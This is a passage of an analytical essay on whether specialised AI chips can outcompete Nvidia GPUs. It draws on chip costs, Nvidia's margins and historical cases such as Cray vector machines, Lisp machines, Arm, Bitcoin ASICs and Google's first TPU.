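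A decode chip may still have trouble achieving even that small advantage. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200's production cost, memory accounts for $2,900, packaging for $1,100, and units that fail during packaging for about $1,000. The two pieces of silicon that do all the arithmetic cost about $900. Even removing them entirely, along with their share of the packaging losses, would save less than a fifth of the production cost. The idle arithmetic units described in the previous section are expensive mainly because of what Nvidia charges for the whole package.

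### Nvidia's margin and its pace

The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, which gives Nvidia a gross margin of about 80% on the chip. Nvidia's company-wide margin is about 73%, and Epoch AI notes that the production cost estimate leaves out research and development. Even so, the assumption of equal markups fits badly when the buyer designs its own chip, as Google and OpenAI do. Such a buyer pays for design and production, plus some margin to a manufacturing partner.

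Suppose a GPU costs $35,000 and the custom chip's only costs are production and its share of a $500 million design. With λ at 49%, the required advantage falls from 12.5 to 2.2 at 20,000 chips, from 2.2 to 1.3 at 100,000, and from 1.6 to 1.2 at a million.

Even these figures are too strict, because the formula can never give an answer below 1. At 100,000 units the custom chip costs $11,400, about a third as much as the GPU. If it ran at half the GPU's speed, it would still do about 50% more computing per dollar of chip cost. But the buyer would need twice as many chips, more servers and probably more power, so this suits an operator with spare electricity.

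A simpler test is whether a custom chip of equal speed would be cheaper than the GPU. If the design costs $500 million, the custom chip becomes cheaper at about 17,500 chips. If Nvidia halved its price, the threshold would rise to about 45,000, and Nvidia would still be selling well above production cost. Its margin therefore gives customers a reason to design their own chips, but also leaves Nvidia room to discourage them by cutting prices.

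Much of the apparent gain from specialisation in Epoch AI's comparison of chips comes from price. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 about 1.9 times. But Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, and the Nvidia chips at what customers pay Nvidia. If a Blackwell GPU were priced near its production cost, its performance per dollar would be roughly five times higher than it is now, and would exceed the TPU v6e's. On peak arithmetic, at least, Google's advantage seems to come from avoiding Nvidia's margin rather than from a better circuit design.

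Nvidia's pace, by contrast, weakens the case for a specialised chip. The formula compares the chip with the GPU on sale when the buyer takes delivery, but designers have to choose their target much earlier. If GPUs improve at 49% a year, a chip twice as fast as today's best GPU would only match the GPU on sale 21 months later. The improvement also comes in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly moved from 2023 to mid-2024, and then the GB200 offered nearly double the H100's. The GB300 raised it by another third two quarters later. A rival that launched just before the GB200 would have lost almost half its lead within months.

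OpenAI's first chip, an inference processor named Jalapeño, is an example of both effects. Herald Business reports that Hock Tan, the head of Broadcom, which developed the chip with OpenAI, told Reuters it is on par with Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's TPUs. But deployment begins in late 2026, when Nvidia will have moved on to Rubin, and the next version of Jalapeño is not due until 2028. By the formula, a chip a generation behind should lose. It could still make financial sense for OpenAI, which does not have to pay Nvidia's margin on it.

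### When customers leave

For decades, sales of CPUs paid for better CPUs, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth's larger argument is that this cycle can also run in reverse. As improvement slows, some users move to specialised chips, and the maker of the general chip has less revenue to spend on the next version. Improvement then slows further, which makes switching worthwhile for more users. Applications with enough demand end up in a "fast lane" with their own hardware, and the rest stay on general chips that barely improve.

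They found signs of this in the finances of chip making. The cost of a leading-edge factory had risen 11% a year for 25 years, while the chip market grew about 5% a year. The number of companies with such factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four in 2014–2016. Over about a decade, Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100%, even though it introduced new manufacturing processes less often. These figures fit the argument, but they don't separate the effect of losing customers from the growing physical difficulty of making chips, which would have raised costs anyway.

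If GPU progress slowed from 49% to 36% a year, the bar for a specialised chip at 100,000 chips would fall from 2.2 to 1.8. There is little sign that lost customers are causing such a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending on the main Nvidia AI chips rose from about $2.6 billion at the start of 2023 to about $48 billion at the end of 2025. While its remaining orders grow that fast, Nvidia won't run short of research money because some customers switch to their own chips. The loop of lost customers and slower progress would become a threat if the market stopped growing, because Nvidia would then have to spread its design costs over fewer chips.

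The argument about manufacturing also fits AI chips poorly. Thompson and Spanuth expected specialised chips to use older processes and so take money away from leading-edge factories. DatacenterDynamics reported that OpenAI's chip would use a 3-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. An order for such a chip helps pay for factories that Nvidia also uses, but competes with Nvidia for their capacity.

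Some fragmentation has happened inside the GPU. Scientists who simulate physical systems often need 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its speed on GPUs doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, compared with every 1.43 years for the 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Scientific users still buy GPUs, but they are in something like the slow lane that Thompson and Spanuth described. AI customers got specialised hardware, called Tensor Cores, without leaving Nvidia. In 2019, The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* cited Tensor Cores as an example of general and specialised circuits sharing one chip, and predicted that the trend would continue.

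### How much specialisation has left to give

The formula gives the advantage a chip needs, but engineers may not be able to achieve it. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) are pessimistic about repeated gains. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how fast a chip should be, given its transistors, size and power. They then divided each specialised chip's actual improvement by the improvement that better transistors alone would explain, which leaves the contribution of design, software and algorithms.

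For Bitcoin mining, that contribution was small once specialised chips existed. Between the first mining chips and those of 2016, performance per unit area of silicon rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, and everything else together for a factor of about 1.7. The large gain came earlier, in the one-time move from general chips to specialised ones. Graphics performance on GPUs showed a similar pattern. Neural networks on reprogrammable chips gained more from design and algorithms, up to sixfold, though over only about four years in a young field.

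A specialised chip therefore gets one large gain, after which further progress for both it and its competitors depends on better transistors. The tenfold advantage that Thompson and Spanuth considered realistic came from moving neural networks off general-purpose processors. GPUs have since made much of the same gain by adding Tensor Cores, so a new AI chip faces a far stronger competitor. Fuchs and Wentzlaff observe that stable, well-understood calculations are the best candidates for specialisation and the first to run out of gains. Their forecasts of the remaining improvement, such as 2.1 to 3.4 times for neural networks on reprogrammable chips, assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nanometres. The industry has gone past that point, so any limit is further away than they expected.

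*Defying Moore*, a 2025 article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a more hopeful estimate, based on a simulated AI chip called Galileo designed for a cheap 12-nanometre process. Averaged over a standard set of benchmarks, Galileo was 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 at inference and 2.2 times as fast at training. A larger version was only 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training, and it was slower at training BERT, the benchmark closest to a modern language model. Nobody has built Galileo, and the comparison favours it because the A100 and H100 results come from real machines with all their inefficiencies. GPUs improving at 49% a year would erase a lead of 1.4 times in about ten months.

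In the article's model, moving from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times, compared with the eight times suggested by the usual rule of thumb, because smaller transistors don't increase memory bandwidth. A designer could therefore choose an older process and lose less speed than expected. Thompson and Spanuth's figures of $30 million and $80 million give a rough idea of the proportional saving in design cost.

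### AI-assisted design

AI could reduce the fixed cost directly by doing some of the engineers' work. In the best-known recent case, OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Tom's Hardware says designing such a chip from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months, and that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. OpenAI's engineers also had some experience, since DatacenterDynamics had earlier described them as finalising a custom training chip. It is therefore unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI.

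Neither company has published what the design cost, so Jalapeño is direct evidence about time but only indirect evidence about money. With GPUs improving at 49% a year, finishing nine to 15 months sooner is worth as much as making the chip 1.35 to 1.65 times faster, provided the first version works. A design that reaches tape-out quickly can still come back from the factory with faults, and the designer then has to correct it and wait again.

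Cheaper design would help small buyers most. Halving a $1 billion design cost lowers the required advantage from 160 to 12.5 at 20,000 chips, but leaves it at about 1.6 at a million. Companies that could never have considered making their own chip might begin to, while OpenAI's decision would hardly change. But Nvidia can use the same design tools. If they raised the GPU's yearly improvement from 49% to 66%, the required advantage at a million chips would rise to 1.8, and the largest buyers would find it harder to compete than before, even if they paid very little for design.

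## When cheap general-purpose chips overtook specialised or costlier machines

At the rate CPUs improved in the early 2000s, they would take about six years to catch up with a specialised machine that started out ten times as fast and never improved. At the slower rate of 2008–2013, they would take about 30 years. Thompson and Spanuth give the electric motor as an example of slow improvement. Around 1919, the Hamilton-Beach company sold a motor for $11.50 that could drive many household appliances. Thompson and Spanuth argue that manufacturers ended up fitting each appliance with its own motor because motors didn't get better and cheaper fast enough for one design to suit every job.

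Cheap general-purpose chips have usually displaced specialised or expensive computers, rather than the other way round. Several makers of such computers have lost their markets this way since the 1970s, although the chips' yearly improvement explains some of those losses much better than others.

### Vector supercomputers

Cray Research, founded by Seymour Cray, delivered its first supercomputer, the Cray-1, in 1976. An ordinary, or scalar, processor needed a separate instruction for each calculation. The Cray-1 was a vector machine, in which one instruction could start the same calculation on up to 64 pairs of numbers, which then streamed through the arithmetic unit. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (1999) reported in *The marketplace of high-performance computing* that it outperformed scalar computers more than tenfold. According to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed*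 (2005), a given amount of sustained computing cost about as much on a Cray-1 as on an Apple II, the best bargain of the day.

Espasa, Valero and Smith calculate in *Vector Architectures* that between 1976 and 1991 vector processors had 16 to 70 times the peak speed of microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, from the same years. Designers could make up for this by using many microprocessors at once, as Intel did in 1985 with the iPSC/1, in which each processor had its own memory. But owners of such machines had to rewrite programs to divide the work and pass data between processors, and the early systems were often unreliable. Industrial customers mostly stayed with vector machines.

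In an October 1989 debate between the two camps on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote that the best microprocessors had already overtaken supercomputers on scalar programs and would do the same on vector programs within a few years. He had found that a mostly scalar program ran faster on Intel's new i860 chip, with an immature compiler, than on a Cray X-MP with a mature one. He wrote in capitals that "nothing will withstand the attack of the killer micros", and expected future supercomputers to contain hundreds or thousands of mass-produced microprocessors, with custom hardware only in the connections between them.

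McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, thought scalar speed was irrelevant. His programs ran more than 100 times faster on a vector supercomputer, the ETA-10G, than on a microprocessor workstation. Work that took the ETA hundreds of hours would have taken the workstation over a year. But he also wrote that a new vector workstation from Ardent was only 20 times slower than the ETA. Its owner could run it 24 hours a day, so a shared ETA would get more done only for someone who had more than 1.2 hours a day on it.

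They also disagreed about memory. A single vector unit has to move 24 bytes to or from memory in every clock cycle, and McCalpin doubted that makers of mass-market chips would pay for so much bandwidth when ordinary programs couldn't use it. Eric Raymond, a programmer, expected chip makers with huge sales to win on speed eventually, because they could spread their development costs more widely than any supercomputer company.

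The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's 500 fastest computers, began in 1993, early enough to cover this shift. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in a test called Linpack. The counts below come from Espasa and colleagues for 1993 and 1997; TOP500's *Architectural Changes* (1995) for 1994; Bell and Gray (2001), in *High Performance Computing*, for 2001; and Tech Monitor for 2004.

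| List | Vector machines | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 310 | 62% |
| End of 1994 | about 200 | 40% |
| November 1997 | 108 | 22% |
| 2001 | 50 | 10% |
| November 2004 | 21 | 4% |

The definitions vary a little. Bell and Gray count 332 vector machines in 1993, and the 1994 figure leaves out some Fujitsu systems that linked many vector processors together. Still, microprocessor machines seem to have reached a majority around 1995, ten years after the iPSC/1. The list also follows new orders fairly closely, since about 160 machines dropped off it every six months, according to Strohmaier's *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*.

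Buyers switched to microprocessors before a single one could match a vector processor. In 1990, a processor in NEC's SX-3 had 68 times the peak speed of a common microprocessor, the MIPS R3000. By 2001, according to Bell and Gray, one vector processor still had the peak speed of six to eight microprocessors. Vector processors kept improving over that period, but microprocessors gained on them by roughly 20% a year. Even the Cray-1 stayed ahead of desktop computers for a long time. The first PC to match its average score on a standard set of scientific loops was a 1994 Pentium, according to *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*.

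Microprocessors beat vector machines on cost before they could compete on speed. Espasa and colleagues point out that a vector machine might sell only a few dozen copies, so design could be the largest part of its cost. It also needed an elaborate memory system with 256 to 1,024 separate banks. Cray built its processors from ECL, a type of circuit that was faster than the CMOS used in microprocessors but much more expensive. CMOS then caught up in clock speed, and in 1994 Digital's Alpha microprocessor ran at 300 megahertz, compared with 240 for Cray's C90.

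Cray responded by continuing its ECL vector line up to the T-90 of 1995, which was not an economic success. It also adopted the newcomers' design, and in 1993 began installing the T3D, a parallel machine built from Alpha chips. The T3D's successor held six of the top ten places on the TOP500 in June 1997, but by then Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, had bought Cray.

Most of the companies that had pioneered the winning design did no better. Thinking Machines held the top four places on the first TOP500 list and stopped making hardware the next year. Of 14 major supercomputer companies in the early 1990s, Strohmaier and colleagues count only four that survived the decade on their own: three Japanese vector makers and IBM, which had hardly been in the business before. Thomas Sterling of NASA called it "the great extinction" in Route Fifty's *Tera Rex* (1999). The companies that did well,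 such as IBM and Sun, also sold their machines to businesses for databases, which helped pay for the hardware.

These firms then faced competition from cheaper machines. In 1994 a NASA project called Beowulf linked 16 ordinary Intel 486 computers into a $40,000 cluster, meeting its target of a billion calculations per second for under $50,000. Beowulf clusters ran free, standard software, so owners could keep using their programs when they replaced their machines. Bell and Gray put the price per processor at about $3,000 for commodity hardware and up to $30,000 for systems tied to one maker's software. Machines made entirely of off-the-shelf parts first appeared on the TOP500 list in 1997, and by June 2004 they made up more than 60% of it.

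Vector machines never lost their advantage in memory bandwidth. They typically reached 30% to 50% of their peak speed on real programs, compared with 5% to 15% for clusters, so one vector processor probably did the work of 25 to 30 microprocessors in 2001. In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, with 5,120 vector processors, took first place on the TOP500 at 2.6 times the speed of an American machine with 8,192 microprocessors. It cost about $500 million. According to the National Research Council, the memory bandwidth of mass-market processors had grown only 23% a year since 1995, much more slowly than their speed. McCalpin was right about memory, but the users who needed a vector machine's bandwidth, in fields such as climate modelling, were too few to support a large industry.

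The TOP500 probably makes the change look more complete than it was. The National Research Council estimates that the list's benchmark, Linpack, overstates the performance of commodity machines by at least a factor of two relative to custom ones. Custom machines also sold for more at the same score. Governments influenced the change too. DARPA, the US military research agency, paid for many of the early parallel machines, and an American antidumping case kept Japanese vector computers out of the US until 2003.

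### Lisp machines

Much AI research in the 1970s and 1980s dealt with symbols and rules, and researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp. Lisp programs constantly check the type of data they are handling, which slowed them down on ordinary processors. At the MIT AI Lab, fifteen researchers also had to share one machine with about two megabytes of memory. A Lisp machine gave each researcher their own computer, with circuits that checked data types during arithmetic.

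Symbolics, which grew out of the lab, sold its first machine in 1981. Lisp Machines Inc., Xerox and Texas Instruments competed with it, and customers tried using the computers for stock trades, airline schedules and loan applications. Withington, who worked at Symbolics, recalled in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that AI and the machines enjoyed "a brief but heady vogue".

Workstations from companies such as Sun were cheaper than Lisp machines from the start but ran Lisp more slowly. In the late 1980s the best Lisp machines still outperformed them, but cost more than $50,000 each. Prices were falling quickly, however. Texas Instruments' Explorer cost $40,000 in 1984. A few years later, Texas Instruments sold a $10,000 kit that turned a Macintosh II into a Lisp machine two and a half times as fast as the Explorer, which was ten times the performance per dollar, not counting the price of the Macintosh.

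Symbolics was in crisis by 1987, six years after its first product. It tried to join the mass market by putting its processor on boards for Sun workstations and Macintoshes. Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics* lists these boards in the company's fourth and last generation of hardware. The company went bankrupt in 1993 or 1996, depending on the account. Sales figures showing when workstations took most of the market are hard to find, but the competition was over within about a decade.

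In the 1989 Usenet debate, Raymond cited Lisp machines as specialised hardware that mass-market chips had already beaten. His explanation fits the prices, but demand for Lisp machines also fell. Many companies had bought them to build expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions with a long list of rules, and lost interest when these proved hard to maintain. Even a much cheaper Lisp machine would have lost some of those customers. The language itself lasted longer, remaining one of AI researchers' two favourites until the mid-1990s, according to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). By then, most could run it well enough on an ordinary computer.

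### Neural-network chips, Cell and ClearSpeed

Few people worked on neural networks in those years, but engineers built special chips for them too. Intel's ETANN, announced in 1989, stored 10,240 weights as electric charges and did its arithmetic with analogue currents. AT&T's ANNA chip recognised about 1,000 handwritten characters a second in the early 1990s. Adaptive Solutions sold a digital chip, CNAPS, with 64 small processors that worked in step. On networks that suited it, each chip was much faster than a desktop computer.

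None of them found a large market. Hooker blames the cost of custom silicon, the lack of shared software and above all the lack of consumers, which left too few buyers to pay for the next version. Ordinary processors had millions of buyers. Espasa and colleagues put the growth in microprocessors' peak speed at 60% a year in the 1990s. At that rate, ordinary processors became 2.6 to 4 times as fast in the two or three years it might take to develop a new neural-network chip. The networks of the time also had few profitable uses, however fast they ran. The GPU later avoided the shortage of buyers because video game players paid for its development.

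IBM stopped developing its Cell line of processors around 2009, despite the chip's large consumer market. IBM, Sony and Toshiba had designed Cell for the PlayStation 3 games console of 2006. It had one conventional core and eight fast, simple ones. Each simple core could work only on data in its own 256 kilobytes of memory, and programmers had to write the instructions that moved data in and out. IBM used an improved version in Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first computer to run the Linpack benchmark at more than 10^15 calculations per second. But few programmers outside games and the national laboratories were willing to do the extra work that Cell required.

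ClearSpeed, a British company, lacked a large market, and its chips were not easy to program. Its 2005 chip had 96 small processors and used little power, but customers had to adapt their programs to the company's own version of the C language. Nvidia's CUDA, released two years later, also required programmers to rewrite their code, but they could try it on a graphics card they might already own.

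A second generation of neural-network chips followed the success of deep learning in the 2010s, and this time there was enough demand for them. Nervana, founded in 2014, designed a training chip with HBM, fast links to other chips and its own compact number format. Intel bought the company in 2016 and announced products for several years, then paid $2 billion for Habana, another AI chip company, in December 2019. Within weeks, Intel stopped work on Nervana's training chip.

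Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, got further. Its processor had 1,216 cores that could each run a different program, and about 300 megabytes of SRAM, far more than a GPU had. This suited irregular calculations that GPUs handle badly. But Nvidia had added Tensor Cores to its V100 in 2017, before Graphcore's first product reached customers. The two chips had almost the same peak speed, about 125 trillion calculations per second. Graphcore doubled that to 250 trillion in 2020, but Nvidia's A100 reached 312 trillion the same year.

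Language models also outgrew Graphcore's memory. The 2020 chip had 900 megabytes of SRAM, while GPT-3, published that year, had 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, these would fill the SRAM of about 390 chips. Graphcore could attach ordinary memory, but then lost much of the speed SRAM had provided. The company had planned its chip when most neural networks could fit on one or a few of them. Hooker notes that specialised hardware pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years, and the most valuable use for Graphcore's chips changed within about that time. SoftBank bought the company in 2024.

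In these contests the GPU held the position the microprocessor had held against Cray. It served a larger market, its software worked on many problems, and a faster version arrived every two or three years. A challenger today therefore has to beat a chip that is both the incumbent and the high-volume product, which the microprocessor makers never had to do. But some of Graphcore's contemporaries did survive, including Cerebras and Groq, and Nvidia later absorbed Groq's design.

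### x86 and Arm

Sales volume and yearly improvement were not enough for Intel to win the market for phone processors. Its x86 family had already taken over personal computers and most servers, and it still dominated the TOP500 in 2013, but nearly all smartphones use processors based on designs from Arm, a British company.

The first Arm processor dates from 1985. Intel's chips were much faster, but an Arm core was small and used little power, which matters more in a battery-powered device. Arm also licensed its designs, so a phone company or its supplier could put an Arm core on the same chip as its own radio and graphics circuits and choose who would manufacture it, whereas Intel sold finished processors.

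Intel had a chance to supply the chip for the first iPhone, which Apple released in 2007 with an Arm chip. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, told *The Atlantic* in 2013 that Apple had offered less than Intel's forecast cost, but that the forecast was wrong and sales were 100 times what anyone had predicted. Intel had also sold its own Arm-based phone chip business shortly before the iPhone's release. It later made low-power x86 chips for phones and tablets and subsidised manufacturers that used them. Its mobile division lost $4.2 billion in 2014, and in 2016 Intel cancelled its next phone chips.

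Arm won the phone market even though its processors were slower, because phone makers needed something else more than speed. The familiar mechanism then began to work in Arm's favour, as phone sales helped pay for better Arm cores and for TSMC's factories, which by the late 2010s could make chips at least as advanced as Intel's. The idea of a one-time advantage that fades with each new chip therefore fits this case poorly.

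Arm's move into servers took longer. Calxeda, an early maker of Arm server chips, ran out of money in 2013, when the available Arm cores were slow and much server software ran only on x86. In 2018 Amazon began renting out servers with its own Arm chip, Graviton. It advertised up to 40% better performance per dollar for the second version than for comparable x86 servers. Part of the saving, as with Google's TPU, came from not paying a chip seller's margin, in this case Intel's.

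The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Arm had about 25% of the server processor market in the second quarter of 2025, up from 15% a year earlier, with x86 holding almost all the rest. Seven years after the first Graviton, Arm was still well short of a majority, and some of its recent growth came from the Arm CPUs that Nvidia sells alongside its GPUs. Intel responded in 2024 with a server processor that had up to 144 small, low-power x86 cores. Arm has grown fastest at cloud companies such as Amazon, which can move their own services to a new chip without waiting for customers to rewrite their software.

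## When specialised chips overtook general-purpose ones

Between 2009 and 2015, specialised chips took over three jobs that general-purpose chips had done first. GPUs replaced CPUs for training neural networks, custom chips replaced GPUs for mining Bitcoin, and Google's first TPU took over much of the company's neural-network inference from CPUs. The new chips were usually at least ten times as good at the job, and none of the changes took much longer than five years.

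### GPUs and neural networks

Nvidia announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, together with a new line of graphics chips (Ferguson, *Nvidia Launches New Architecture for Its Graphics Chips*, 2006). The chips were aimed first at "hardcore gamers", who could buy a card for $449 or $599 (Associated Press, *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*, 2006). The following year, Nvidia offered the finished CUDA compiler as a free download (Nvidia, 2007). Researchers had tried neural networks on GPUs since at least 2004, but they had to express their calculations as graphics operations. With CUDA they could write something close to ordinary C.

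In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data, on a GeForce GTX 280 gaming card with 240 small cores. The card was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core desktop CPU running well-optimised software, with the largest speedups for the largest networks. It trained a network with 45 million weights on a million examples in 29 minutes, which took the CPU more than a day. The biggest comparable networks they found in earlier papers had fewer than four million weights.

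These speeds depended on careful programming. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the GPU spent only 0.5% of the time calculating and the rest moving data to and from the computer's main memory. They avoided this delay by keeping all the weights on the card throughout training. A network made of many small overlapping pieces sped up only about tenfold, because its matrices were too small to use the GPU fully.

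Most specialists in computer vision took notice only in 2012, because of an annual contest called the ImageNet challenge. Entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the best entry was wrong on 28.2% of photographs in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that was wrong on 16.4%. The runner-up, which used older methods, was wrong on 26.2%.

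AlexNet had 60 million weights, and the team trained it on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. The same network trained on CPUs would have been just as accurate, but at the speed ratios Raina and colleagues measured, training might have taken from two months to more than a year. GPUs made the experiment practical, but the team also needed the contest's 1.2 million labelled images and a new training technique. The neural network mattered too, since a team from Amsterdam had used a GPU to train a conventional image classifier in 2011 without a comparable jump in accuracy.

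Adoption was then very fast. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers of the field, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote that researchers had "largely forsaken" this kind of network before the 2012 contest. The vast majority of contest entries used one in 2013, and nearly all did in 2014.

Google at first trained large neural networks on CPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) trained a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three servers, each with four gaming GPUs. The servers needed fast InfiniBand links because copying one GPU's weights over ordinary Ethernet would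 have taken at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds per training image.

These researchers did not have to pay for chip design, because sales to gamers had already funded it. In the quarter that ended in January 2016, more than three years after AlexNet, Nvidia's gaming revenue was $810 million and its data-centre revenue was $97 million, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results*. Over the following year, data-centre revenue reached $830 million, but Nvidia's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) still put gaming revenue at $4.1 billion. Neural-network researchers thus benefited from about ten years of GPU improvements before neural networks made up a large part of the GPU market.

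GPUs took over the arithmetic of training, but the servers still had CPUs. Each of Coates and colleagues' servers had eight CPU cores and four GPUs. GPUs had also become less specialised than the graphics chips of the 1990s. Nvidia's *2013 Annual Report* (2013) called them "general purpose processors". Researchers could try new kinds of neural network on them without waiting for a new chip.

### Bitcoin mining

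Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's public ledger. A miner's computer combines a summary of the block with a trial number and runs the result twice through a function called SHA-256. If the output, called a hash, is below a target, the miner wins newly created coins. Otherwise the computer tries another number. The trials are independent, and each needs only 80 bytes of data, so memory bandwidth hardly matters.

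Bitcoin miners went through four kinds of hardware in about four years. The Next Web (2018) dates the public release of GPU mining software to October 2010. Lecture slides from the University of New Mexico's *Bitcoin Mining* date the first use of FPGAs to about June 2011. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. ASICs designed only for mining followed in 2012, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and they quickly displaced both GPUs and FPGAs. The efficiency figures in the table below are rough estimates from typical power ratings.

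| Hardware | Date | Million hashes per second | Million hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | 1–20 | about 0.1 |
| GPU | October 2010 | 20–800 | about 2 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | about 800 | 10–20 |
| Small ASIC (Antminer U1) | December 2013 | 1,600 | about 800 |

CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, estimates that the Antminer U1 was 700 times as efficient as a standard 2009 CPU, while the figures in the table imply several thousand times. On either estimate, the largest single gain came when miners moved to ASICs. The first ASIC was made with a 130-nanometre process that was about ten years out of date, and it still beat GPUs with much smaller transistors.

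Most of a GPU's hardware was wasted on mining, because hashing never used its circuits for graphics and fractional numbers. Ordinary computers also lacked the slots and cooling for many cards. Miners could tolerate errors, since a wrong hash carried only a small chance of missing a winning block. According to the New Mexico slides, running a card 50% faster than its rated speed was worthwhile even if 30% of its results were then wrong, because 1.5 times 0.7 is 1.05, a gain of 5%.

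The change was fast partly because the algorithm was fixed. Bitcoin's users could have replaced SHA-256 only by agreeing to switch their software together, and the switch would have made every miner's ASICs worthless. A chip designer could therefore put the whole calculation into silicon with little risk that it would change. Software was hardly an obstacle, since miners ran one small program and had no customers whose own programs would need to run on the new chips.

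Miners also knew what a better chip would earn. A chip that computed twice as many hashes per second earned twice as many coins on average, and its owner could sell them the same day. During 2013 the price of a bitcoin rose from about $13 to more than $1,000. Many miners paid for machines months before delivery, which helped new companies cover the fixed cost of their chips.

Bitcoin's rules then made the older hardware uncompetitive. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its mining puzzle about every two weeks so that miners find one block every ten minutes on average. If new ASICs increase the network's total speed 100-fold, the puzzle becomes 100 times as hard, so a GPU earns a hundredth as many coins for the same electricity. *Bitcoin Mining Hardware Has Consolidated Into an Oligopoly* describes each generation of hardware as making the previous one unprofitable in this way. According to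 a calculation in the New Mexico slides, the owner of 100 good graphics cards would wait about 173 years to find one block at a later level of difficulty.

AI has no such rule. A more efficient chip can lower the price of tokens, but an old GPU still produces as many as before, and its owner can keep running it as long as the tokens sell for more than the electricity costs. A data centre can therefore keep using GPUs profitably for years after its owner starts ordering other kinds of chip.

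After Bitcoin miners moved away from GPUs, miners of Ethereum, another currency whose algorithm needed a lot of memory bandwidth, still relied mostly on them until Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022. Bitcoin ASICs did not soon face a successor. CoinDesk (2020) reported that no new technology had improved efficiency as much as the earlier switches between types of chip. Global X's *Bitcoin Mining Is Set to Turn Greener* puts the efficiency gain since 2014 at about 36-fold but describes it as slowing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that most of the improvement after the first ASICs came from better transistors.

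### Google's first TPU

Google had considered GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips for its data centres since 2006, but decided each time that the few programs that would benefit could run almost for free on spare CPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition neural networks would force it to double its data centres. The Hot Chips slides for the same work, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, give a higher figure of two to three times Google's whole fleet if it used only CPUs.

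Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, while buying GPUs for training. Its engineers started with FPGAs but dropped them when the chips could not match GPUs. They then designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months, and it was running in data centres in 2015.

The chip had a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 cells for multiplying and adding. Each cell worked with 8-bit whole numbers and completed 700 million steps per second, giving the chip a peak of 92 trillion operations per second. It also had 28 megabytes of on-chip memory for intermediate results. It left out most of what makes a CPU or GPU flexible, and control circuits took up only 2% of its area. It relied on a CPU to send its instructions over the same kind of connection that a graphics card uses.

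Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips Google was using at the time, an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80 GPU. They ran six Google applications that made up 95% of the TPU's work. On average, weighted by actual use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Excluding the host computer's power, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU. With the host's power included, it did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU. Google kept its chip prices secret, so they used performance per watt as a proxy for performance per dollar.

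Individual applications differed widely from the averages. One ran 60 times as fast on the TPU as on the GPU, and another ran no faster. Much of the TPU's advantage came from limits on response time. Developers of one application wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which limited the GPU to batches of 16 requests and 37% of its maximum output. The TPU could handle batches of 200 within the same limit and reach 80% of its maximum.

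Like a modern GPU in decode, the TPU spent much of its time waiting for memory. It could fetch only 34 gigabytes per second, and four of the six applications were memory-bound. On average it reached less than a quarter of its peak speed. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the TPU would have been about three times as fast with the K80's memory. They concluded that a huge, cheap resource can be cost-effective even at low utilisation. The idle arithmetic units described earlier are therefore not by themselves a reason to expect GPUs to be displaced.

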